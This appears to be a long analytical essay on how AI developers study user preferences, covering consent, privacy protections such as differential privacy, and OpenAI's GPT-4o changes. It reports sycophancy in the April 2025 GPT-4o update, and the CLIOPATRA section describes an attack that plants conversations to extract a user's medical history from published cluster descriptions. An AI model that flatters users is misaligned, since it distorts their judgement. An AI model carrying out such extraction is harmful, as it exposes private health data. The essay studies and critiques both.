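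Feeling understood is a real benefit that companies shouldn't dismiss. But trying three chatbots for a few minutes tells people little about the effects of using one for a year. People may not notice the quality of advice either. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), the style of AI advice that participants liked best did not significantly improve accuracy, and the style that improved it most ranked third in their preferences. People's choices therefore deserve much more trust when they can see what they are getting.

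Kleinberg and colleagues favour reflective preferences because they assume these are the user's real ones. The argument for this assumption is that people often regret impulsive choices but rarely regret having thought something through. *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for wellbeing, objects to training on judgements of single sessions because such judgements favour immediate satisfaction.

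People's reflective preferences may not deserve priority over their behavior. In a survey, people can endorse hard work without having to do it. Reflective preferences can also be narrow-minded, as when Twitter users asked to see less of their opponents. And a company could justify almost any restriction by claiming to serve users' deeper wishes.

One way to meet these objections is to look for choices that people make on reflection and that require them to give something up. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest tracking how many users voluntarily add break reminders to their feeds. Similarly, a company could let students choose, at the start of term, to have the assistant ask for their own draft before it helps with an essay. If Ruth turns this on and leaves it on through several Sundays, her choice is evidence of her wish to learn that a survey could not provide. She has also chosen the restriction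 herself, which answers most of the charge of paternalism. If she keeps turning it off, the company should take her requests more seriously.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn or their circumstances change. An assistant could aim at what someone would want if better informed, but this works only if the person is discovering what they wanted all along. If an addictive product changes what someone wants, their new preferences are no better informed than the old ones, and we can't tell from the preferences alone which to serve.

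Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an assistant to norms suited to its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. It leaves hard choices to the person while helping them choose well, respects their values even when a passing request conflicts with those values, and doesn't manipulate them or help them harm others. The assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but the norms govern how it uses those preferences.

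*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the argument that companies already train on norms without saying so. A rater who judges which reply is more helpful or truthful is applying a standard, and may not want either reply for herself. The paper also points out that these ratings don't update as users and the world change.

The difficulty is deciding who writes the norms, since a company could pass off its own tastes or commercial interests as the ethics of good assistance. Norms can also conflict. Respecting Ruth's autonomy favours writing the essay, while respecting her values favours teaching her. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should negotiate the norms. Here that would include teachers and other students. Negotiation would be slow and might not produce agreement. But a company can't avoid norms by relying on data, because it applies one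 whenever it tells raters what to look for. Publishing its norms would at least let people object.

For tone, length and format, a company should mostly follow users' choices, because users see the result at once and can easily ask for something else. When the effects come later, as with the highly rated Claude conversations that risked distorting users' judgement, it should give more weight to what users say on reflection and to measured outcomes. It has to rely on norms to decide what the assistant owes to people outside the conversation, whose preferences appear in neither the records nor the surveys. In Ruth's case, the company could reasonably help with an essay when she asks, offer to teach her, and let her set a stricter default in advance. But it can't decide from her preferences alone whether to write work that she will hand in as her own, because that is partly a question of fairness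 to her classmates.

### Why low use may not mean low demand

Anyone who relies on usage data has to account for users' expectations, because users request only what they believe an assistant does well. A count of requests can therefore put their wishes in the wrong order. Suppose 40% of users would like help checking a tenancy agreement, but only a tenth of them expect the assistant to get it right. Another 5% want limericks, and all of them expect good ones. Then 4% of users would ask about tenancy agreements and 5% would ask for limericks. Limericks would rank higher in the records, although eight times as many people want help with tenancy agreements.

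Over time, people may even stop wanting what they can't get, so a survey can miss such a need too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum on how preferences adapt to what is available.

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people stay away from a product for one of three reasons: it gives them too little, they have something better to do, or they fear being drawn in. A company would respond to each differently. Making an assistant more charming, for example, wouldn't help someone who avoids confiding in it because she worries about depending on it. High use is also ambiguous. Shi and colleagues note that some people who would rather talk to a human turn to AI because nobody is available.

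To find out whether people use an assistant less for a task because it performs poorly, a company can improve its performance on that task for a random half of users, tell them about the improvement, and compare how often the two halves use it for the task. This could show, for example, whether scientists rarely ask Claude for ideas because they expect poor ones. If use doesn't rise, the company still has to find out why, since people may not have believed the announcement.

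The table below matches each kind of question with evidence that can answer it, and with evidence that people easily mistake for an answer.

| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Evidence that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency: how often do people use the assistant for this? | Usage analytics with measured error rates | Recalled use, or the share of people who have "ever" done it |
| Satisfaction: are people happy with the help they got? | Ratings from a random sample of users, with a follow-up question some days later | Volunteered ratings, or the length of conversations |
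| Unmet need: what do people want but not get? | Interviews that include non-users and people who left, then a trial of an improved version | Low use |
| Long-term benefit: are people better off months later? | Randomised trials that measure the outcome itself, such as an exam taken without the assistant | Return visits, or people's own estimates of what they gained |
| Acceptable limits: what should the assistant refuse or discourage? | Evidence of harm, weighed against published norms that users and others affected helped to write | The number of requests or complaints |

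## Privacy and consent: what each method asks of users

Users agree to usage analytics when they accept an assistant's terms, probably without reading them. Surveys ask them to choose to take part. A research panel would ask for far more, perhaps a year of conversations, including private ones about the people they live with. Fewer people agree to each further step, and those who do may want different things from an assistant than those who don't, so a company that chooses a method for privacy reasons also affects whose wishes it learns about.

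### What users agree to

The first four rows below describe Anthropic's consumer plans.

| Method | How people agree | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Usage analytics | Accepting the general terms | A share in a count or a group description |
| Training on chats | A setting they can switch off | Whole conversations, kept for up to five years |
| In-product ratings | Pressing a button | The whole conversation around the rated reply |
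| Surveys and interviews | Accepting an invitation | Their answers and some account data |
| Opt-in panels | Joining a particular study | Their history with an assistant |

Usage analytics requires the least from users. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the January and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's privacy policy. Both let Anthropic use conversations for research without relying on consent, and the July version adds research on how AI affects society. The January version gave "legitimate interests" as the legal ground, and the July version added "scientific research". Under European law, a company with a legitimate interest may use people's personal data without asking them first, unless their interests outweigh its own. People can object only if they know about the use, and they can be included in a study without knowing about it.

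Training on chats requires more agreement, though people dispute how much. Anthropic had earlier committed not to train on them, with exceptions such as conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) then gave users of the Free, Pro and Max plans a setting that allows it. The retention period is five years for users who allow training and 30 days for the rest. The change covers only new or resumed chats and excludes business customers. Anthropic presented it as giving users a choice, while Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out.

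Anthropic's policy allows training on users' chats unless they opt out, but existing users also had to choose a setting by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. (The original deadline was 28 September, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.) A compulsory choice is better than a switch hidden in a menu. Still, someone who clicks through a pop-up to get back to work has hardly thought about it, so her setting is poor evidence that she is happy to share her chats.

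Opting out also has exceptions. Anthropic may still train on conversations that its systems flag for safety review and on those that users report. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) explains that when a user gives a thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. If someone who has switched training off talks to Claude for an hour about her divorce, then presses thumbs down because the last reply was too long, Anthropic stores the whole conversation. A company could avoid this by letting people send only the reply they are rating.

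Panels and interviews ask each person for consent, but even careful consent covers only the person who gives it. If Ruth joined a panel like the one at Rutgers, the researchers would receive details of her flatmate's quarrels and illnesses along with her essays, without the flatmate's consent.

### How consent changes who is in the sample

Suppose 20% of an assistant's users discuss intimate matters with it and are more reluctant than other users to share their conversations. The table shows how the sample changes under three consent rules, using invented rates of agreement.

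| Consent rule | Intimate users included | Other users included | Intimate users' share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| General terms | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| A setting that is on unless switched off | 80% | 95% | 17% |
| Opt-in panel | 5% | 15% | 8% |

The panel, which requires the strongest form of consent, gives a figure less than half the true one, while the method with the weakest form gives the most accurate sample. Because the panel leaves out the people who care most about their privacy, a company that relied on it might conclude that few people confide in its assistant, and might then give little thought to how it handles those conversations.

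METR's part of the Anthropic pilot used Claude Code conversations only from people who had allowed training on their data. If programmers with confidential projects refuse more often, METR's speed-up figures may not apply to that kind of work. This problem is less likely to affect its comparison of older and newer models, as long as the same kinds of people allowed training throughout.

If a provider's terms permit research on everyone's conversations, it can measure the distortion that comes from studying only people who allowed training. It can ask the same fixed questions about all conversations and about those people's conversations, then publish the difference for each topic. But someone who switched training off may believe she also refused research. Although the terms don't support that belief, she would have some reason to feel misled, so the company should explain next to the setting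 what it doesn't cover.

Stricter consent also helps the research, because it lets researchers read the conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could check what their "expressing" category contained only because participants had agreed to have their conversations read. A company could combine the two methods by measuring its classifier's errors on a consenting panel and running the classifier on all its traffic to estimate how common each use is. Since error rates vary with the type of conversation, the company would have to recruit a broad panel and check sensitive topics separately.

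Weak privacy can distort the full records as well. Mehta (2026) warns in *CanaryBench* that people who fear seeing their questions in published analytics may stop asking about topics such as domestic violence, immigration or misconduct at work. Usage records would then understate interest in these topics, and no choice of sample could correct that.

### Where layered protections can fail

Providers that analyse conversations without asking each user for consent rely on technical protections. Anthropic Insights removes identifying details, applies the aggregation threshold and uses a model for a final check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* also describes a separate version for safety work, whose results a few authorised staff can trace to individual accounts. The promise of anonymity therefore applies only to the research version.

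Removing names and addresses leaves descriptions that can identify someone just as well. Anyone in a village with one vet would recognise "a vet who wants to leave her husband". Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) also point out in *URANIA* that the removal depends on a language model following an instruction. It may work less well after the company changes models, and no one can calculate in advance how often it will fail.

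Thresholds protect people by hiding small groups, but readers can use published totals to work out what was hidden. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% showed low frustration and 29% medium. The system withholds the remaining category because it is too small, but anyone can work out that one conversation showed high frustration. This is harmless unless someone can tell whose conversation it was. A large cluster can also expose people if it describes a recognisable group, such as the members of one congregation, because whatever it reveals applies to all of them.

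A model also does the final check, grading each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary needs at least a 3 to pass. The model may fail to flag a detail that identifies someone if recognizing it requires local knowledge the model lacks, as in the vet example.

Mehta's CanaryBench measures one kind of privacy failure, in which a summary repeats identifying text word for word. He generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted unique strings, such as invented e-mail addresses, in about 60% of them. He then clustered the conversations and had software describe each cluster by quoting examples from it. The descriptions leaked at least one planted string in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. When he published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and filtered the descriptions for identifying patterns, no planted strings leaked, but the number of published clusters fell from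 54 to 32.

Only 51 of the 1,835 planted strings leaked, or about 3%, which makes the 96% leak rate less alarming. The descriptions quoted so little that most strings had no chance to appear. The zero leak rate offers limited reassurance, because Mehta's filter looked for patterns that included those of the planted strings, and he notes that such filters miss identifying descriptions. The filter probably prevented most of the leaks, since all 32 remaining clusters still contained planted strings. His threshold also counted only conversations, so one person with 25 similar conversations could have formed a publishable cluster. Anthropic's threshold counts both conversations and people.

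The main lesson for providers is never to publish quotations from conversations as examples of a cluster. Anthropic Insights writes general descriptions instead, which makes accidental copying much less likely. CanaryBench doesn't test what happens when someone tries to make such a system leak.

### The attack on a copy of Clio

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested whether an attacker could learn a user's private information from Clio's cluster descriptions. The researchers used a local copy of Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, rather than the live system. They generated medical conversations in which imaginary patients gave their age, gender, symptoms and disease, and mixed these with real conversations from WildChat. The attacker knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom, planted his own conversations in the data, and then read only the published cluster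 descriptions. He could learn the patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, and when he named a disease, he was almost always right.

The attack is more serious than one would judge from the 65% alone, because its precision lets an attacker know when he is right and act on what he learns. The model's privacy check missed major leaks, and a human reviewer might miss them too, because the attacker could disguise the leaked information in the published descriptions. With 100,000 conversations in the data, the attack succeeded less often but was just as precise.

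Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the weakness before publishing. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how feasible the attack was, and described protections it was exploring, such as better detection of sensitive content and tighter limits on access. The researchers doubt these measures will be enough without a mathematical guarantee.

### The audit, and why it doesn't settle the matter

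For the pilot, Anthropic commissioned a team at Imperial College London's AI Security and Privacy Lab to try to identify users or otherwise break the privacy standard that Anthropic had written. It gave the team two weeks, $1,000 in Claude credits and the clusters it was about to publish.

Anthropic sets a fairly demanding privacy standard. It assumes a competent, determined outsider who has the best available AI models and any information the public could find. The outsider succeeds by learning something sensitive about an identifiable person, or by narrowing a description to a small enough group. How small depends on the subject. Twenty possible people would be much too few for a cluster about ending a relationship, but less worrying for one about swimming.

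The Imperial team identified no one, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Although the link revealed nothing about any particular user, Anthropic planned to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially in response.

The audit and the attack tested different things, so their results don't conflict. The Imperial team studied the results of an ordinary run, whereas the attacker in Annamalai and colleagues' study had interfered with the data before the run. Anthropic considers such interference possible but far too difficult for the reward. It publishes the dates of a study's sample only afterwards, so an attacker wouldn't know when to plant conversations or what question the researchers were asking. The planted conversations would also have to be picked in the random sample, end up in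 the same cluster and get past both automated and human review.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that the pilot weakens this argument. Outside researchers now help design studies, so they or their acquaintances may know the question, and an attacker can read the published clusters. The main remaining obstacle would be the number of conversations the attacker had to plant, potentially millions, but Annamalai and colleagues cite a claim that malicious actors already do this routinely. The attacker they describe is both a dishonest researcher and the person who plants conversations. Anthropic treated these as two separate adversaries. It considered the researcher only as someone who might slip a harmful question into a study, which its staff would probably notice, and it assumed that the person planting conversations knew nothing about the study.

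Random sampling protects users better than this exchange suggests. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, so that each has a 1 in 400 chance of being included. An attacker can plant more conversations of his own, but he can't make the study include his target's. The experiment always included the target's conversation. With random sampling, a 65% success rate would fall to about 0.2%. Someone with 50 conversations about her illness would be more exposed, with a 12% chance that at least one was in the sample. Each further study would also give the attacker another chance.

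Anthropic therefore seems right that the attack is a poor way to learn about a particular person today. But its critics are right that the audit didn't test this, and that users' safety depends on both the system and how each study happens to be run. Traffic, access and the cost of generating conversations can all change. Anthropic could learn more by letting an outside team create accounts for imaginary patients, making sure a real run includes those patients' conversations, and having the team try to expose them by planting other conversations.

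### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy replaces such judgements about attackers with a mathematical limit. It compares two runs of the same analysis, M, on datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them lacks a single conversation. The analysis includes random noise, so each run could produce many different reports. For any set E of possible reports, the analysis must satisfy

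Pr[M(D) is in E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in E] + δ

whichever of the two datasets has the extra conversation. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one conversation can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, which can be zero.

Suppose a classmate thinks there is a 50% chance that the data contain a particular conversation Ruth had about cheating. If δ is zero, no published report can justify raising his estimate above 51% when ε is 0.04, or above 73% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the limit is 99.3%, which gives Ruth very little protection. These limits hold whatever else he knows and whatever else is in the data, including conversations he planted there.

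The price is noise. For a simple count, a common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large errors rare. Its typical size, measured as a standard deviation, is

typical noise = √2 × most conversations one user can add to the count / ε

If ε is 1 and each user contributes at most one conversation, the published count will typically be off by about 1.4. Protecting users who may each contribute up to 50 conversations raises the typical error to about 71. An error of that size hardly matters for a cluster of 10,000 conversations, but it makes the count for a cluster of 100 almost meaningless. It therefore obscures rare uses first, including those a company most needs to find, such as signs of a crisis.

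Protecting only one conversation at a time avoids this, because the noise stays at 1.4 however many conversations people have, but the guarantee then covers much less than most users would expect. The limits add up across conversations, so an ε of 1 for one conversation becomes an ε of 12 for Ruth's twelve Sundays in a term. In principle, some results could then be about 160,000 times as likely with her conversations as without them. An outsider might find out that she regularly hands in essays she didn't write, even if they learned little from any single Sunday.

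### Urania and its use on image requests

Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to produce cluster descriptions with such a guarantee. It groups conversations with a clustering method that adds noise, then adds noise to each cluster's size and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. A language model chooses up to five words for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts these words within each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones. A model then writes the description from those words alone, so it can't quote the conversations.

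To measure how much privacy protection worsened the results, Liu and colleagues ran Urania and a simplified version of Clio on public conversations and compared the topics each found. Each ε value below is the sum of the privacy losses they allowed for the clustering, the cluster sizes, the word counts and the word list.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Share of the simplified Clio's topics found |
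|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

Even the "high" setting has an ε at which the guarantee is weak, and it produced only 300 topic clusters, compared with about 3,700 at the lowest setting. Actual leaks are usually much smaller than the worst case that ε allows, so these settings may still have protected people reasonably well. But a company that chose Urania for its mathematical guarantee would get little assurance from it at an ε of 17.

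A language model that compared the two kinds of description chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, but when rated separately as summaries of the original conversations, both kinds averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Because both were poor summaries, this result doesn't show that Urania protects privacy without losing quality, and it doesn't make up for the missing topics.

Google later reported a much stricter use of the method. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to make or edit images. They obtained about 800 clusters, from floor plans to jokes about baldness, with a total ε of at most 0.04. The formal guarantee made the study possible, because nobody had to look at an image or an individual request, which Google's rules for users' images would have prohibited.

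Random sampling helps explain how ε could be so small. Suppose, for illustration, that an analysis has an ε of 3 for the conversations it includes, and each conversation has a 1 in 500 chance of inclusion. The ε for the whole procedure is then about 0.04, because any given conversation probably had no effect on the result. This is the same protection that Anthropic claims from sampling, expressed as a number. It depends on keeping the sample secret, since an outsider who knew that a conversation was included would face only the weaker limit of 3.

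The results are detailed enough to be useful to a product team. Among images made for social media, nearly 80% of conversations involved people, and users started again with nearly the same request about twice as often as they asked for a small change. That might mean small changes don't work well, or that people enjoy seeing another version, so the team would have to ask them. The noise was too great for Tucker-Ray and colleagues to make precise comparisons of how long or complex requests were in different categories.

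They also write that the guarantee makes it "impossible for the LLM to reveal sensitive data", which goes too far. Differential privacy limits what one conversation can add to a report. If hundreds of employees discuss an unannounced product with an assistant, the product could still appear in a cluster, because its appearance wouldn't depend on any single conversation.

Their guarantee covers single conversations too, but this matters less with an ε of 0.04. For someone with 50 image conversations, the total ε is 2, which could raise a 50% suspicion to at most 88%. That still gives some protection, though much less than the headline figure suggests.

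Peter Kairouz, one of CLIOPATRA's three authors, works at Google Research and also helped write *URANIA*. This is relevant to CLIOPATRA's conclusion that only formal guarantees are sufficient, since Google has built a system that offers them. It doesn't cast doubt on the attack's results, and the paper gives a fair reason for choosing Clio, which is better documented than its rivals.

### Limiting what each person contributes

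A company that wants to protect all of a user's conversations together has to limit how much each user can affect the result. This is difficult in Urania because one person's conversations can change the clusters themselves as well as the counts within them, and Liu and colleagues left the problem for later work. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing clusters with a list of concepts fixed in advance. The system scores each record against the list, adds up each person's scores and scales the total down if it exceeds a cap. It then adds noise and gives a language model only the resulting numbers to write from.

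With a cap of five, for example, Ruth's 30 conversations about essays would count as five, each with a sixth of its usual weight. At an ε of 1, the typical noise in a count would be about 7, instead of the 42 needed if all 30 counted in full. But the cap also gives heavy users less weight, which moves the company's measurement from a share of conversations towards a share of people.

Razeghi also notes that a report can be private and still be wrong. A language model given accurate figures might reverse a comparison or mention a concept that isn't in them, so his system checks every claim against the released figures. He tested the system on complaints about financial services and on Amazon and Yelp reviews, but tested user-level privacy protection only on the reviews. Conversations with an assistant may be harder because they change subject more than a restaurant review does.

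Because the list of concepts is fixed, it will miss uses that nobody thought of. A provider could therefore look for new uses through clusters that only a few staff may see, and publish only noisy counts from fixed categories. The clusters would still have no mathematical guarantee of privacy, but far fewer people could exploit them.

### The privacy cost of asking

An interview collects less text than a year of chats, but it can be more revealing because the questions are directly about people's hopes and fears. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic collects account data along with the answers. It may combine a participant's answers with aggregated summaries of their Claude use, link them to their answers in other studies, and share them with outside researchers or journalists, depending on choices the participant makes during the session. Anthropic employees who need the answers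 for their work can read them.

People who took part in December 2025 agreed to different terms from those for later sessions. Anthropic promised to separate their answers from their user IDs before its product and research teams read them directly. The notice for later sessions doesn't include this promise. In December, Claude could also draw on participants' earlier conversations during the interview if they had turned on its memory, so an interview might touch on things they hadn't meant to bring up. Anthropic has kept the two sets of terms separate, which is fair to those who agreed to the first.

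A participant may also consent to more than she realises. The policy for study participants allows Anthropic to use their answers to train models, and Anthropic relies on consent only where it asks for it at the time. Someone who has switched off training on her chats could therefore contribute to training by accepting an interview. Explaining this in the invitation would probably reduce participation, but those who took part would know what they had agreed to.

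Linked studies have to connect survey answers to users' accounts, and that connection creates much of the privacy risk. A company can reduce the risk by joining the answers and usage records under a random code, then deleting the list that matches codes to accounts. It could not survey the same people again without the list, so a study with a follow-up would have to keep it until the second round.

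Publishing transcripts, as Anthropic did with its first 1,250 interviews, lets outsiders check the company's conclusions but puts interviewees' privacy at risk. Interviewees describe their work and lives, so removing their names doesn't make the transcripts anonymous to colleagues. The risk is higher for people who have unusual jobs or come from countries with few participants. The two people who posted their own transcripts had at least read them first. A company could give every participant that chance by showing them the de-identified version and letting them delete parts of it before publication.

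A company can study some sensitive questions without learning anyone's true answer by using randomised response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s. To estimate how many students hand in essays that an assistant wrote, a company could ask each student to toss a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails, whatever the truth is. Nobody else can tell whether a student who says yes was answering truthfully or following the coin toss.

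Half the answers are truthful and a quarter are a yes produced by the coin, so the company can work out the true share:

true share = 2 × observed share − 0.5

If 40% of students say yes, about 30% have handed in such an essay. A yes is three times as likely from a student who has done it as from one who hasn't, which gives differential privacy with an ε of about 1.1. Here the protection applies before the answer reaches the company, so students don't have to trust its staff or its security. With 1,000 students, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 3 for a direct question, though a direct question is useless if students lie. Students should flip a real coin, since they have no reason to trust a virtual one whose result the company could record.

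## Turning the evidence into changes in model behaviour

Suppose the coin-toss survey shows that 30% of students hand in essays an assistant wrote, and interviews suggest that many regret it. Developers can't yet act on these results, because a finding about students in general doesn't determine what the assistant should do when Ruth pastes in her next question.

### From a finding to a change

The company first has to describe the behaviour it wants precisely enough that two people reading the same conversation would usually agree on whether the assistant had shown it. For example, "support learning" is too vague, but "if a student has said she wants to learn to write, ask for her own draft before offering text" is specific enough to test.

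It then builds a test from the pattern it observed. The test needs conversations like those that went wrong, and similar ones in which the new behaviour would be a mistake, such as one where a shop owner asks for a product description. Without the second kind, an assistant that demanded a draft from every user would get a perfect score.

A company can change an assistant by editing its system prompt, the instructions placed before every conversation. The edit takes effect within hours and is easy to undo. Further training changes the model more deeply but can also alter behaviour that nobody meant to touch. Some companies also write down how their models should behave, as in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A written rule can guide training, and outsiders can object to it if the company publishes it.

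Before release, the company runs its test on the new version and usually tries it on a small group of users. After release, it measures the same behaviour in ordinary conversations and asks users again, preferably some weeks later. In Ruth's case, it would want to know whether she moved to a competitor and how she did in an exam without the assistant.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar process, in which outside experts also check the company's definitions before it changes the model. This is useful because a mistake in a definition is hard to notice later, when the same definition is used to both train and test the model.

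### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to GPT-4o's training. However, none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made that work part of its release process.

The offline evaluations OpenAI did run, which are prepared sets of tasks in areas such as maths, coding and chat, generally looked good. So did its A/B test, which compared the reactions of users given the new version with those of users who had the old one. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B results rather than these impressions.

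The Decoder gives a harsher account, based on a *New York Times* investigation. It reports that a version known internally as HH became the favourite because users returned more often, and that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing. In both accounts, though, people who had tried the model had doubts, and the company gave more weight to users' reactions.

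A bigger A/B test wouldn't have helped, because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between replies and return visits all reflect whether people like a model, not whether it is flattering them. Testing the changes separately didn't help either, because each one, including those to memory and the freshness of the model's data, had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see a problem with the model's behaviour. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. So measuring again in use caught the problem, but only after the update had gone out in a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had 500 million weekly users.

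OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to list known limitations with each update. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and comment on them directly. Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. This rule is the most important change, but its value depends on whether OpenAI will use it to stop a version that users like.

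OpenAI's account of the episode gives no sycophancy rate for the update or for the version it restored, so outsiders can't tell how much the rollback reduced sycophancy. Experts quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that fully addressing the problem would take more substantial changes than a rollback to how companies develop and train models. Cheng and colleagues' tests support this view, because they showed the same tendency in models from several companies.

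### What the protests and the 0.1% showed

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After many requests from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) said that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas to another model, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

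The protests showed that some people cared a great deal about GPT-4o. They couldn't show how many did, because people who were content with GPT-5 had little reason to write in. They also couldn't show that GPT-4o was good for the people who missed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes it as known for a people-pleasing style, so part of what users wanted back may have been a milder form of the behaviour OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Restoring the model was still reasonable, because people had been given no time to prepare for losing a tool they relied on, and OpenAI could find out more while they went on using it.

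In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Its main evidence was that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure counted all users, but Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could choose a model. If subscribers made up 5% of users, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. If each person who used GPT-4o chose it on one day in four, 8% of subscribers would be using it.

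The number of people is also uncertain. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* estimates roughly 800,000, which assumes a base of 800 million users, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify the base. Even a tenth of that estimate would be a lot of people to disappoint.

The low figure doesn't measure demand very well either, because OpenAI had made GPT-4o harder to use. People had to pay for it and select it in place of the default. From September 2025, the company also tested a system that could switch sensitive or emotional messages to another model partway through a chat. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained the system after what he called "strong reactions" from GPT-4o users (quoted in Willison, 2025). Someone who valued GPT-4o for emotional conversations might have given up on it because of the switching.

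OpenAI reports that the feedback from August directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company improved the models' personality and their help with creative work, and let users choose a base style, such as "Friendly", and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Adjustable settings are a sensible way to act on a preference that only some people share. But the announcement includes no results from asking former GPT-4o users whether the new models suited them. The models evidently didn't suit some of them, since Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that people were building their own replacements. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* dates the withdrawal of GPT-5.1 to 11 March, less than a month after GPT-4o's.

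The 0.1% figure is a fair reason to put engineering effort elsewhere, but neither it nor the protests can show how much the remaining users would lose. OpenAI could have found out by asking a random sample of people who had used GPT-4o in the past month what they used it for, moving half of them to the new model, and comparing how the two halves were doing some weeks later.

### Sensitive conversations

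OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress. It had worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors. Some wrote ideal replies, and others rated replies from different models. The company wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies for three kinds of conversation, trained the model to follow them, and measured how often it still fell short.

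| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users showing signs in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in poor replies, real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Drop in poor replies, clinicians' ratings | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |

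The rows use different baselines. For real use and the automated tests, OpenAI compared the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o. The two figures for the prevalence of suicide risk also cover different things. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

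A share of 0.15% is 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users, so these conversations matter despite their rarity. The estimates are shaky, because classifiers give unreliable counts of anything this rare. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms and that the estimates may change substantially.

The drop in poor replies is more reliable than the prevalence estimate. Suppose half the flagged messages are harmless and both models answer those acceptably. The measured rate of poor replies will then be half the true rate for each model, but the percentage drop will be correct. For self-harm, though, OpenAI attributes the drop to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so not all of it can be credited to training.

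The automated tests make the improvement look larger than it probably was. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases that its existing models had handled badly. This helps to find faults but makes comparisons between models unfair. If two equally good models each failed in 100 of 1,000 situations, with no connection between their failures, then on a test made of the first model's 100 failures, the first would score 0% and the second about 90%. OpenAI warns that these scores don't represent ordinary use, and it would need to keep adding the new model's own failures to the test.

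The clinicians' ratings are the best check on these results, because the automated graders apply the same guides that OpenAI used to train the model. But the check isn't fully independent, since OpenAI chose the clinicians and used their advice in training. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If they called half of all replies undesirable, they would agree half the time by chance, so 74% would be about midway between chance and perfect agreement. Random disagreement makes two models look more alike than they are, so the real improvement over GPT-4o may have been larger than 39% to 52%.

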